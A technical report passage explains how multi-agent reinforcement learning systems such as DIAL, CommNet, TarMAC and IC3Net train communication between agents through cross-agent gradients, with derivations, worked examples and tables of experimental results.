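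DIAL multiplies each error by the slope ∂Q/∂m̂, which depends on what the receiver saw and did. While the predicted Q-values are still near zero, the average push on the message is proportional to the average of reward times slope. Suppose the receiver's untrained network happens to have these slopes:

| s₂ | Action | Slope ∂Q/∂m̂ | Reward if s₁ = 0 | Reward if s₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | +1 |
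| 0 | 2 | 0.3 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0 | −1 | +1 |

The rewards average zero in both columns, but reward times slope averages (−0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.0)/4 = +0.1 when s₁ is 0, and −0.1 when s₁ is 1. Training raises the message when s₁ is 0 and lowers it when s₁ is 1, so the receiver can start to tell the two apart. The average products would be zero if the slopes cancelled, for instance if all four were equal, but random starting weights make that unlikely.

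### The switch riddle

The first full experiment is based on a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a warden picks a prisoner at random and takes them to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner sees whether the bulb is on and can switch it on or off, which leaves a one-bit message for the next visitor. The prisoner may also announce that every prisoner has visited the room. The team earns +1 for a correct announcement and −1 for a wrong one.

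With three prisoners, an episode lasts at most six days. RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without parameter sharing, and clearly beat agents that could not communicate. DIAL with shared parameters learned much faster than RIAL, and sharing sped up both methods. In the protocol that DIAL learned, the bulb shows whether one or two prisoners have visited. It never has to show three, because the third prisoner to visit makes the announcement.

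Foerster and colleagues calculate that four prisoners and up to ten days allow 4^354,288 joint policies. DIAL with shared parameters did best. DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL with sharing, and RIAL without sharing did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. Sharing helped even RIAL, which has no cross-agent gradient, probably because it is hard for separate networks to settle on the same code.

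### Two games with handwritten digits

The other two games use MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In colour-digit MNIST, each of two agents sees a digit in red or green, sends one bit and then chooses between two actions. Agent 1's reward is

r(1) = 2·(−1)^(u₁ + c₁ + d₂) + (−1)^(u₁ + d₁ + c₂)

where u is an action, c a colour (0 or 1) and d a digit. Agent 2's reward swaps the indices. If agent 2 reports whether its digit is odd or even, agent 1 can always make the larger term positive and earns 2 on average. If agent 2 reports its colour, agent 1 can secure only the smaller term and earns 1 on average. Reporting odd or even also explains more of the variation in r(1), so return and prediction error favour the same message here.

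DIAL substantially outperformed RIAL, which drifted between poor protocols. Agents without communication averaged zero reward. Only DIAL with shared parameters reached the best protocol.

Although the game defines a separate reward for each agent, Foerster and colleagues trained both agents on the sum r(1) + r(2). RIAL needs this shared reward because agent 2's message can change only agent 1's action, which affects only r(1). If each agent were trained on its own reward, agent 2's messages would have no effect on its reward, so RIAL could not train it to send useful ones. DIAL would still train agent 2's messages, because it backpropagates agent 1's error in predicting r(1) through them. Lin, Li and colleagues call such a sender altruistic.

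The published results can't show this difference, because adding the rewards together makes the receiver's outcomes the sender's outcomes too. The switch riddle can't show it either, because it has only one reward. Other researchers have since used DIAL in a game with opponents.

In multi-step MNIST, the agents see grey digits and exchange one bit per step. At the fifth step, each guesses the other's digit, and the team receives a reward of 0.5 for every correct guess. Only four of the bits arrive in time, which is the fewest that can distinguish ten digits, and the receiver has to remember them until the end. RIAL failed to learn the task. DIAL with shared parameters reached optimal performance, and its agents learned a four-bit binary code for the digits. The team gets no reward when an early bit arrives, but backpropagation can link the error in the final guess to that bit.

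DIAL is still in use. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) uses it to train agents that each watch one section of a computer network and warn each other about attacks. When some threats had gone undetected, these agents outperformed agents trained with QMIX, a standard method for training cooperative teams without explicit messages.

### Other ways to turn messages into bits

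DIAL's receiver gets continuous values during training and bits afterward. If the sender's outputs aren't far enough from zero when training ends, the receiver will misread them. Researchers have tried several replacements for the noise unit. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), for example, keeps DIAL but sends symbols through a Gumbel-softmax, which Havrylov and Titov also used as a continuous approximation to sampling a symbol.

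Vanneste and colleagues compared five options within DIAL:

- DIAL's own noise unit.
- Plain straight-through rounding, which sends a bit and, on the backward pass, treats the rounding as if it had changed nothing.
- The Gumbel-softmax.
- The Gumbel-softmax with straight-through rounding.
- A new combination, which adds noise and rounds on the forward pass but uses the derivative of DIAL's smooth unit on the backward pass.

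In their number-matching task, five agents each receive a number from 0 to 255, send one message and say whether everyone received the same number. In the bit-error task, ten agents do the same with the numbers 0 and 1, but half the time one of the three bits in a message flips in transit. In both tasks, the team gets one point for each agent that answers correctly. The table lists returns at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

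| Method | Number matching (maximum 5) | Bit errors (maximum 10) | Speaker and listener, DIAL | Speaker and listener, COMA-DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL's noise unit | 4.60 | 9.90 | −22.3 | −13.1 |
| Straight-through rounding | 4.97 | 5.14 | −32.2 | −23.5 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 4.59 | 9.89 | −21.5 | −14.1 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 4.76 | 9.84 | −24.2 | −15.2 |
| Noise unit, straight-through | 4.67 | 9.91 | −30.0 | −13.3 |

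Plain straight-through rounding came close to the maximum in number matching after about 5,000 training iterations, while the other methods only began to improve after 15,000. Without noise, even a tiny output produces a clear bit, so the sender doesn't first have to learn to produce large outputs. But when bits could flip, the same method did no better than guessing, and its agents sent identical messages for 0 and 1. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise helps agents explore different codes, and that without it they never find one that works despite errors.

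They recommend their new combination because it was the only method that never failed, but that is generous for the speaker-and-listener game under DIAL, where it came fourth out of five. It did well in a version with several listeners, where only it and the Gumbel-softmax clearly beat agents that didn't communicate. The earlier *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the best choice depends on the task, which fits the later results better.

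The comparison also omits part of the original algorithm. In these experiments, the network that writes messages takes only the agent's observation as input, not its incoming messages. Agents therefore can't relay information they receive, and the term of μ that passes through a receiver's reply is always zero.

In *Emergent Quantized Communication*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022) point out that Gumbel-softmax performs poorly with large alphabets, and that each message needs one number for every symbol in the alphabet but conveys only one symbol. They instead round each number in a continuous message separately and use a straight-through gradient.

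### Unbiased gradients through a discrete channel

In all five methods, either the derivative doesn't belong to the message the receiver got, or the receiver later gets a different kind of message from the one it trained on. *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise* (Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues, 2020) removed this mismatch with shared random noise, the scheme that *Learning what to say and how precisely* later extended.

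Suppose the channel can carry four messages and the sender wants to convey z = 0.30. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into four bins of width 0.25. Both agents draw the same noise value, between −0.125 and +0.125, say 0.08. The sender adds it to z to get 0.38, which falls in the bin from 0.25 to 0.5, and sends that bin's number. The receiver takes the centre of the bin, 0.375, and subtracts 0.08 to get 0.295.

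The error, here −0.005, is the distance from the noisy number to the centre of its bin. Because the noise range is exactly one bin wide, the noisy number is equally likely to land anywhere in a bin, whatever z is, so the error is uniformly distributed and independent of z. The decoded number is therefore statistically the same as z plus independent noise, and the derivative of that sum with respect to z is 1. In a single round, a small change in z usually leaves the transmitted integer unchanged. But the average loss changes just as it would if z had passed through a smooth, noisy channel, so the gradient is unbiased.

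Freed and colleagues tested this with two agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent sees the other's goal but not its own, and can send 40 bits per step. Agents using the scheme learned almost as fast as agents that sent real numbers, and much faster than agents that treated messages as actions. When the channel also flipped up to 10% of the bits, treating messages as actions failed completely. To handle such errors, both agents apply the same random shuffle to the meanings of the messages, so that the effect of an error doesn't depend on which message the sender chose. The scheme had more trouble in a search task, where it got stuck in a solution that agents with real-valued messages escaped, and learning became unstable when bits could flip.

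As in colour-digit MNIST, each agent receives the sum of both agents' individual rewards. An agent earns its own reward by approaching its own goal, so a message about the other agent's goal mainly helps that agent. Because the rewards are summed, this help also raises the sender's return, so a sender trained on its own return can learn to send the message.

The original scheme works only for numbers between 0 and 1. *Learning what to say and how precisely* allows any real number, so designers can add it to existing networks without restricting their outputs. It also charges the sender for long messages, using the cost

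log₂(2|z|/δ + 1)

where δ is the bin width. A number close to zero costs almost nothing, and one 7.5 bins from zero costs 4 bits. The sender's weights then receive a gradient from the receivers' losses and another from this cost, which favours silence unless a message helps enough.

In a grid game, a speaker trained this way used an average of 0.25 bits for a goal that came up 51.5% of the time and about 16 bits for one that came up 0.3% of the time. Adding the scheme to four existing systems, including IC3Net and TarMAC, cut the number of bits by a factor of ten or more. Performance was usually equal or better, though it varied widely between runs in the hardest tasks. All of these experiments used a common reward.

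Training still requires access to the receiver's network. Lin and colleagues, who name DIAL as the precedent for their reciprocity gradient, avoid this by learning models of the other agents from public behaviour. For cooperative agents, Freed and colleagues suggest that the receiver send the gradient back to the sender over the same discrete channel, encoded in the same way as the messages.

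## CommNet and TarMAC: one network under a team reward

CommNet, also from 2016, treats all the agents as one network that outputs everyone's actions, whereas DIAL's agents are separate networks joined by a channel. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, Arthur Szlam and Rob Fergus introduced CommNet in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*. TarMAC, a later system, keeps the differentiable channel but lets each receiver give different weights to different messages. Both systems use a team reward, so it makes no difference whose reward trains a message, but they differ in how much each receiver's results affect each sender's training.

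### Averaged hidden states

In CommNet, an encoder turns each agent's observation into a list of numbers, its hidden state h. The agents then go through a few rounds of communication, usually two, before they act. In round i, agent j combines its hidden state with its incoming message c:

hⱼ(i+1) = f( hⱼ(i), cⱼ(i) )

cⱼ(i+1) = 1/(J − 1) · Σₖ≠ⱼ hₖ(i+1)

J is the number of agents, and f is a small network whose weights all the agents share. Each agent sends its hidden state as its message and receives the average of the other agents' hidden states. After the last round, a decoder converts each hidden state into action probabilities, and the program samples an action for each agent.

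Suppose f is a single layer, so that hⱼ(i+1) = φ(H·hⱼ(i) + C·cⱼ(i)), where H and C are matrices of weights and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Stacking all the hidden states into one long list h gives

h(i+1) = φ( T·h(i) )

For three agents, the matrix T consists of these blocks, with C̄ = C/(J − 1):

| | From agent 1 | From agent 2 | From agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To agent 1 | H | C̄ | C̄ |
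| To agent 2 | C̄ | H | C̄ |
| To agent 3 | C̄ | C̄ | H |

This is an ordinary layer of a feed-forward network, except that its weight matrix repeats two blocks. The repetition lets the program add a row and a column of blocks when a new agent arrives, without new weights. The order of the agents doesn't matter.

In backpropagation, the block that carries agent 2's state to agent 1 also carries agent 1's error back to agent 2. With ten agents, each sender contributes a ninth of what each receiver gets, and a ninth of each receiver's error comes back. The sender therefore gets the average of the nine errors, so each receiver's error has equal weight in changing the message.

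### When separate controllers amount to one

Sukhbaatar and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate fully under a team reward. They argue that giving each agent its own controller is then no different from treating the agents as pieces of one larger controller.

We can check this with the gradient formula from the coin game. Once the network has computed the action probabilities, the agents' actions are sampled independently, so the log-probability of the joint action is the sum of the individual log-probabilities. Let A be the team's advantage. The large controller changes the weights θₖ of agent k in proportion to

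A · Σⱼ ∂log πⱼ/∂θₖ

If agent k had its own controller and maximised its own return, with its own advantage Aₖ, the update would be

Aₖ · Σⱼ ∂log πⱼ/∂θₖ

Under a team reward, Aₖ equals A for every agent, so the two updates are the same.

With individual rewards the argument fails, because the large controller no longer has a single advantage A. Suppose two cars approach a junction, car 1 sends a message announcing itself, and car 2 brakes. Car 1 does better than expected by 0.5, and car 2 does worse than expected by 0.2. Training car 1's message on the sum of the two advantages, +0.3, makes it more effective at getting car 2 to brake. Training it on car 1's advantage alone has the same effect, but stronger. Training it on car 2's advantage makes it less effective. All three are possible objectives for "one large controller", but a separate controller for car 1 would be trained only on the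 second.

Even under a team reward, the equivalence covers what the agents maximise, but not what each one needs to know in order to learn. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* proves an older result for agents with identical payoffs and no messages. If each agent follows the gradient of its own policy, the weights change exactly as they would under joint gradient descent, even if the agents don't know one another's actions. This works because one agent's weights don't affect the probabilities of another's actions in a given situation. In CommNet they do, through the messages, so agent k needs derivatives from every receiver's network, which it would miss if it trained only on the log-probability of its own actions.

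In one of CommNet's tests, the agents produce a single output together. The task is to answer a question about a short story, and each sentence of the story gets its own agent. After two rounds of communication, the program adds up the agents' hidden states and produces an answer from the sum. All the messages are trained on the loss from that one answer, so no agent has separate interests for a message to serve. The mean error over 20 types of question was 7.1%, against 15.2% when the agents couldn't communicate.

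### Sampling at the actions, backpropagation between agents

CommNet uses both of the training methods that the report has contrasted so far, in different places. After an episode, the program changes the weights by

Δθ = Σₜ [ ∂log p(a(t) | s(t), θ)/∂θ · (G(t) − b(s(t), θ)) − 0.03 · ∂/∂θ (G(t) − b(s(t), θ))² ]

where a(t) is the joint action, s(t) contains all the agents' observations, G(t) is the sum of the team's rewards from step t onward, and b is a learned baseline.

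The first product is REINFORCE. Only the actions are sampled, and the formula contains no log-probability for a message.

The messages get their training inside the derivative of log p. Take the last round of communication and let agent k send to agent j. The chain rule gives

∂log πⱼ/∂hₖ = ∂log πⱼ/∂cⱼ · 1/(J − 1)

for the effect of k's message on j's action, and backpropagation continues from hₖ into the weights that produced it. The score function is therefore needed once, where the actions leave the network. Everything before that point is ordinary backpropagation.

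The second term trains the baseline to predict the return. The baseline is an extra output of the same network, so the gradient of its prediction error also flows back through the messages. CommNet's messages are therefore trained, to a small extent, to make returns predictable, as DIAL's are.

A simple game shows that messages can be trained in much the same way whether agents learn from reward or from correct answers. Five agents are drawn from a pool of 500, and each must pull one of five levers. The team's reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled, and each agent knows only its own identity number. CommNet agents pulled 94% of the levers on average when they learned from reward, and 99% when they were trained on the correct lever for each agent. Gradients passed between agents along the same path in both cases. Agents without communication reached 59% with either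 kind of training, which is a weak baseline because choosing levers at random would give 67%.

### The traffic junction and a small battle

CommNet's best-known test is the traffic junction, which later researchers adopted as a standard task. Cars enter a 14 × 14 grid from four directions and follow assigned routes through a crossing. The grid holds at most ten cars at once. At each step, a car either moves forward one cell or brakes. It sees only the 3 × 3 area around it, but can communicate with every other car.

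Each collision carries a penalty of 10 points. At each step, each car also adds a penalty of 0.01 points for every step since it arrived, which discourages traffic jams. Sukhbaatar and colleagues add up these penalties and give every car the total. They could have penalized cars individually, since a car that brakes for another delays itself. An episode lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if any cars collide.

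In the second task, a team of five agents fights five programmed opponents on a 15 × 15 grid. Each fighter dies on the third hit. The team loses a point if it fails to win, plus 0.1 points for each unit of health the enemy has left. The opponents share their vision, which gives them an advantage.

The main comparison is with agents that send discrete symbols. In each round, an agent samples one symbol, and training reinforces this choice like any other action. Each agent receives a list of the symbols that at least one other agent sent. Of the two other baselines, one has no communication, and the other joins all the agents through a fully connected network without the repeated blocks. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs for a feed-forward network (FF), a simple recurrent network (RNN) and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a more reliable memory.

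| Model | Junction failures, FF | Junction failures, RNN | Junction failures, LSTM | Battle wins, FF | Battle wins, RNN | Battle wins, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 20.6 ± 14.1% | 19.5 ± 4.5% | 9.4 ± 5.6% | 34.2 ± 1.3% | 37.3 ± 4.6% | 44.3 ± 0.4% |
| Fully connected | 12.5 ± 4.4% | 34.8 ± 19.7% | 4.8 ± 2.4% | 17.7 ± 7.1% | 2.9 ± 1.8% | 19.6 ± 4.2% |
| Discrete symbols | 15.8 ± 9.3% | 15.2 ± 2.1% | 8.4 ± 3.4% | 29.1 ± 6.7% | 33.4 ± 9.4% | 46.4 ± 0.7% |
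| CommNet | 2.2 ± 0.6% | 7.6 ± 1.4% | 1.6 ± 1.0% | 44.5 ± 13.4% | 44.4 ± 11.9% | 49.5 ± 12.6% |

CommNet is clearly better than discrete symbols at the junction with all three kinds of network. The battle results are much less certain. CommNet has the highest average in each column, but with an LSTM it leads discrete symbols by 3 points, while its own runs vary by more than 12 points.

CommNet's advantage was also small on a harder map with four connected junctions and up to 20 cars. CommNet failed in 22.5 ± 6.1% of episodes, compared with 28.2 ± 5.7% for discrete symbols and 26.9 ± 6.0% without communication. On an easy map with two one-way roads, discrete symbols worked nearly as well as CommNet, failing in 1.1% of episodes compared with 0.3%.

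Many of the vectors that the trained cars contributed to the shared average were close to zero, even when the hidden states behind them were not. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that the cars communicated little because their messages were averaged, which would make many simultaneous messages hard to tell apart. With only two cars at the junction, they found that certain messages came from a car in one specific place and coincided with the other car braking where the two might collide.

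### What the discrete baseline leaves open

CommNet's communication system worked better at the junction than a system of sampled symbols. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cross-agent gradient, because the systems also differ in several other ways.

A CommNet message contains 50 real numbers, while a discrete message is one symbol. Havrylov and Titov point out that real values let a sender encode much more information. The messages also combine differently. If two cars both send the discrete symbol for "approaching from the north", the receiver gets the same input as if only one had sent it, whereas an average would differ. Sampling discrete symbols also adds noise, because a car can send different symbols in identical situations.

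The experiment would need at least one more baseline to separate these effects, such as real-valued messages trained with the score function, or CommNet with a stop-gradient on every message. Later evidence suggests that the gradient matters more than real-valued messages, because Freed and colleagues trained agents through a discrete channel and they learned about as fast as agents with real-valued messages. But the tasks were different, so we can't infer how much each effect contributed at the traffic junction.

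The agents in the fully connected baseline are also parts of one differentiable network, so errors can pass between them as they do in CommNet. Yet in the battle this baseline did worse than agents with no communication. Letting gradients pass between agents is evidently not enough, and the shared blocks probably contribute much of CommNet's success by giving the network far fewer weights to learn.

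None of these baselines changes the reward. The discrete agents learn from the same team return as CommNet's agents, so the results don't show how either method would perform with individual rewards.

### Signatures, queries and values

CommNet gives every message the same weight, which is wasteful when agents need different information. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rescue team, where "smoke is coming from the kitchen" matters to the firefighter but hardly at all to the bomb disposal expert.

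Their solution is a form of attention, the mechanism that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use to combine information from different words. A message from agent i has two parts. The signature kᵢ is a list of 16 numbers that describes whom the message is for, and the value vᵢ is a list of 32 numbers with the content. Each receiver j produces a query qⱼ, also 16 numbers, that describes what it needs. The score for a message measures how well query and signature match:

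sⱼᵢ = qⱼ · kᵢ / √d

where d is the length of the signature, so √d is 4. A softmax over all the senders' scores gives the attention weights αⱼᵢ. The receiver's input is then the weighted average of the values:

cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ · vᵢ

The weights depend on both the sender's signature and the receiver's query, so neither agent decides them alone. The sender doesn't name a recipient, but a car's signature might in effect mean "for cars travelling east". An agent also receives its own message and can give it a high weight, which is useful once the agent has reached its goal and no longer needs advice.

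Agents receive messages at the next time step. They can also communicate a second time before acting, in which case each agent updates its hidden state with what it received and then produces a new signature, query and value. As in CommNet, all agents share one set of weights.

### How a receiver's loss reaches each sender

Let Lⱼ be the receiver's loss and let uⱼ = ∂Lⱼ/∂cⱼ be its derivative with respect to the combined message. Raising cⱼ in the direction of uⱼ would increase the loss. Because cⱼ is a weighted sum of the values, the gradient for sender i's value is

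∂Lⱼ/∂vᵢ = αⱼᵢ · uⱼ

A receiver that gives a message a weight of 0.7 passes 70% of its error back to that sender's value, and a receiver that gives it a weight of 0.01 passes back 1%.

The signature affects the loss by changing the attention weights. Increasing one weight by a small amount changes the loss by uⱼ · vᵢ times that amount. But the weights must sum to one, so raising the score of one message takes weight away from all the others. The derivative of the softmax is

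∂αⱼₙ/∂sⱼᵢ = αⱼₙ · (1 − αⱼᵢ) if n = i, and −αⱼₙ · αⱼᵢ otherwise

Multiplying these by uⱼ · vₙ and adding up over all senders n gives

∂Lⱼ/∂sⱼᵢ = αⱼᵢ · uⱼ · (vᵢ − cⱼ)

The score is qⱼ · kᵢ/√d, so one more step of the chain rule gives the gradient for the signature:

∂Lⱼ/∂kᵢ = αⱼᵢ · [ uⱼ · (vᵢ − cⱼ) ] · qⱼ/√d

The gradient depends on how the sender's value differs from the average that the receiver already gets. If the value would reduce the loss more than that average does, training moves the signature toward the receiver's query, so the receiver gives similar messages more weight in future. If the value would reduce the loss less, training moves the signature away from the query.

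In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same two formulas for attention between words in a language model. They compare the score gradient to an advantage because it measures how much better one source is than the current average. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that the gradients for a receiver's scores always sum to zero, so senders compete for each receiver's attention.

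For example, suppose three agents each send one number to a receiver whose input should be larger, so u = −1. The weighted average of their values is 1.7.

| Sender | Attention weight | Value | Gradient for the value | Gradient for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | −0.70 | +0.49 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | −0.20 | −0.46 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Gradient descent moves each quantity against its gradient, so all three values rise. A's value rises most because the receiver's attention weight on A is the largest. Attention also shifts from A to B, whose value is the most useful, so B will get a larger share of the receiver's error at the next update.

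Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. A useful value gets more attention, so the receivers that use it train it more strongly, which makes it still more useful to them. The gradients for a sender's signature and value both contain the factor αⱼᵢ, so a receiver that gives a sender almost no attention also gives it almost no training that could make its messages worth attending to. When one sender gets nearly all the attention, the average is almost equal to its value, so the gradient for its signature vanishes while its value still receives nearly the whole error.

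When several agents receive the same message, the gradient for its value is the sum of αⱼᵢ · uⱼ over the receivers. CommNet weights all receivers equally in this sum, while TarMAC weights them by attention. Under a team reward, the weights affect only which aspects of the team's task the message serves. If each receiver's loss came from its own reward, the weights would determine how much each receiver's reward influences the message.

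In TarMAC, a joint critic supplies the number that multiplies each log-probability. This separate network predicts the team's return from all the agents' hidden states and actions, so every receiver's loss contains the same estimate. The agents don't need the critic after training. Das and colleagues expect it to make the gradients less noisy than separate critics would, because it takes everyone's actions into account. But *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, in theory, both kinds give the same update on average and the joint critic's updates vary more. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for critics that use the agents' histories. A critic can also train messages directly if its prediction error is backpropagated into them. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent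 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains messages through both the critics and the receivers' policies.

The policy gradient formula in the TarMAC paper multiplies this estimate by the gradient of the log-probability of agent i's own action with respect to agent i's weights. Because the agents share weights, the gradient of the log-probability of each receiver's action also covers the weights that produced the messages it received. If the agents had separate weights, the formula would leave out the effect of agent i's messages on the other agents' actions.

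### Different goals, and a second round

Das and colleagues made a search game from SHAPES, a set of images of coloured shapes on a grid. Four agents move around an image, each seeing a 5 × 5 patch, and look for a shape of a given colour. At each step, every agent receives the same reward, which is the fraction of agents on their goals. The "no attention" baseline averages the messages, as CommNet does. The table gives success rates, with standard errors over five runs.

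| Model | 30 × 30, all seek red | 50 × 50, all seek red | 50 × 50, two seek red, one green, one blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 95.3 ± 2.8% | 83.6 ± 3.3% | 69.1 ± 4.6% |
| No attention | 99.7 ± 0.8% | 89.5 ± 1.4% | 82.4 ± 2.1% |
| TarMAC | 99.8 ± 0.9% | 89.5 ± 1.7% | 85.8 ± 2.5% |

Attention makes no difference when all agents have the same goal. It seems to help when their goals differ, but the 3.4-point gap is about as large as its standard error. Most of the improvement comes from communication, with or without attention.

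In one game, agent 2 was looking for red and happened to pass a blue shape. Agent 4, which was looking for blue, began to attend to agent 2's messages and later reached the blue shape. Agent 2's message didn't help agent 2 find red, but agent 4's success raised the reward for the whole team, including agent 2.

On the hard traffic junction, the second round of communication had a much larger effect than attention did:

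| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No communication | 74.1 ± 3.9% |
| CommNet | 78.9 ± 3.4% |
| TarMAC, one round | 84.6 ± 3.2% |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 97.1 ± 1.6% |

TarMAC with one round beat CommNet by 5.7 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.7. The systems also differ in more than attention, since CommNet was designed around REINFORCE and TarMAC uses a critic. Adding a second round to TarMAC, with nothing else changed, raised success by 12.5 points, so this is the stronger result. A third round brought no further gain.

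The second round helped more than larger messages did. Messages whose value was a single number worked almost as well as messages with 64 numbers. A second round lets a car pass on what it heard in the first, which a longer message can't do. The receiver's error then travels back along the same route, and each stage multiplies it by an attention weight. If the receiver gives the relay a weight of 0.5 and the relay gives the original sender 0.4, a fifth of the error reaches the original sender's value by that route, ignoring the layers in between.

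Das and colleagues also had four agents look for a fireplace in simulated houses, using only first-person images. TarMAC's agents succeeded in 68.9% of episodes, compared with 64.3% when messages were averaged and 62.1% without communication. Communication improved speed more than success rate. TarMAC's agents took 83 steps on average, while agents that didn't communicate took 187.

### Attention doesn't always beat averaging

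Other researchers have found attention's advantage less dependable. In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023) compare averaging and attention within CommNet. Each agent gets a label and has to say how many other agents got the same one. With three agents and 24 possible labels, averaging scored 0.993 out of 1 and attention 0.847. With 16 agents and three possible labels, averaging scored 0.564 and attention 0.492. Attention did not outscore averaging in any of their settings.

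The averaging agents chose messages that preserved information when averaged. In a small version of the task with eight labels, each message consisted of two numbers. One grew roughly exponentially along the list of labels and the other roughly logarithmically, so the average of almost any two messages was enough to identify the two labels behind it. The task also suits averaging because counting requires every message, so attention has nothing to filter out.

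Unlike most of CommNet's successors, this experiment gives each agent an individual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As in colour-digit MNIST, an agent's message affects only the other agents' rewards, so a sender couldn't learn what to send from its own reward. But the program backpropagates each receiver's loss through the channel, and with three agents and eight labels the averaging agents scored 0.998, compared with 0.380 without communication. The cross-agent gradient is probably not the only cause of this improvement, because each agent also needs its hidden state to remember its own label, and that same state is the message. No agent loses by informing the others, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when their interests conflict.

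CommNet and TarMAC still serve as baselines. In *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025) trained both on a traffic junction with five cars. TarMAC's measures of communication efficiency settled after about 400 training epochs, while CommNet's took between 1,000 and 1,700. But TarMAC ended with the lowest success rate per message of the five systems tested. A second round of communication lowered this ratio by 38% for TarMAC and 29% for CommNet. Doubling the number of messages would halve the ratio if success stayed the same, so the smaller drops suggest that the extra round improved success.

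Specialised designs may not be necessary. In *Learning what to say and how precisely*, a policy built from a standard transformer matched or outperformed TarMAC and three other specialised systems in nearly every task, including the traffic junction. This fits the idea of one large network, since a transformer's attention layers can pass information between agents as they do between words.

### Why soft attention leaks to competitors

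Das and colleagues consider TarMAC poorly suited to competition. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every agent receives at least a trace of every other agent's message. They warn that this "leakage" of the sender's state can compromise the sender's strategy.

A small weight does little to hide a message from a rival. If the rival's input contains 1% of a real-valued message and the other messages are predictable, its network can recover the content by multiplying by 100. The rival also produces its own query, and can learn to match it to the sender's signature, which increases the weight. The sender can change its signature in response, but it has no option to send nothing.

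During training, the leak also works in the other direction, because a weight of 0.01 passes 1% of the rival's error back to the sender's value. Unless a stop-gradient blocks this error, training makes the message slightly more useful to the rival. Das and colleagues conclude that an agent should decide whether to communicate before it decides where to direct its message, so they combine TarMAC with the gate from IC3Net.

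## IC3Net: individual rewards on a shared network

IC3Net keeps CommNet's shared weights and averaged messages, but it trains each agent on its own reward and adds the gate that TarMAC lacks. Singh and colleagues designed it for agents that cooperate, compete or do both. An agent's own reward trains its movements and its gate, but other agents' rewards still train the content of its messages.

### A gate in front of each message

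Every agent runs a copy of the same LSTM. At each step, the LSTM combines the agent's observation with the incoming message c and updates the agent's hidden state h. One output layer turns h into probabilities for the agent's movements. A second small network turns h into a probability of communicating at the next step, and the program samples the gate g, which is 1 (open) or 0 (closed). Agent j then receives

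cⱼ = 1/(J − 1) · C · Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖ·hₖ

where J is the number of agents and C is a matrix of shared weights. If every gate is open, this is CommNet's average multiplied by C.

The divisor stays at J − 1 when gates close, which shrinks the receiver's input. With three agents, one of them silent, a receiver gets the remaining sender's hidden state multiplied by one half. The gate also applies to all receivers at once, so an agent can't inform a partner while excluding a rival.

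A closed gate blocks the cross-agent gradient as well as the message. The derivative of receiver j's loss with respect to sender k's hidden state, along this link, is

∂Lⱼ/∂hₖ = gₖ/(J − 1) · Cᵀ · ∂Lⱼ/∂cⱼ

where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. At gₖ = 0 the whole expression is zero. A stop-gradient would also make it zero, but the receiver would still get the message.

### Several large networks in theory, one in practice

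The CommNet paper describes all the agents as one large network. Singh and colleagues argue that this view requires a single loss, so agents with different rewards cannot be trained. They therefore describe IC3Net as several large networks, one for each agent's reward, but add that the program can still run one large network.

One large network can have several losses, so the old view didn't rule out individual rewards.

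With three agents, network 1 outputs agent 1's action. It includes agents 2 and 3 only as sources of messages, and its loss trains those messages to benefit agent 1. Networks 2 and 3 each contain a copy of agent 1, and their losses train its messages to benefit agents 2 and 3. The actual program has only one agent 1, whose weights receive all of these updates. Agent 1 therefore learns how to act from its own reward and what to send from the rewards of the agents that receive its messages.

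| Part of agent k's behaviour | Whose return trains it | Route of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Agent k's | Log-probability of k's movement |
| Gate | Agent k's | Log-probability of k's gate decision |
| Content of messages | The receivers' | Log-probabilities of the receivers' movements and gates, backpropagated through k's open gate |

The gate partly makes up for what the summed individual losses leave out. Suppose a predator announces where the prey is, a rival arrives and the predator's reward drops. The lower return makes the predator's gate less likely to open in that situation, but it doesn't correct the content of the announcement.

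An agent's own return influences its messages through replies, and also indirectly, because the hidden state is also the agent's memory. A predator that has to remember which cells it has searched will transmit some of that memory whenever its gate is open. Neither route accounts for how the receivers' movements affect the sender's reward.

### Settings in the released code

This account assumes that the program doesn't detach the messages, meaning that it doesn't place a stop-gradient on them. The published equations contain no stop-gradient. Singh and colleagues also credit backpropagation through continuous messages for IC3Net's efficient training, and detaching every message would prevent that backpropagation.

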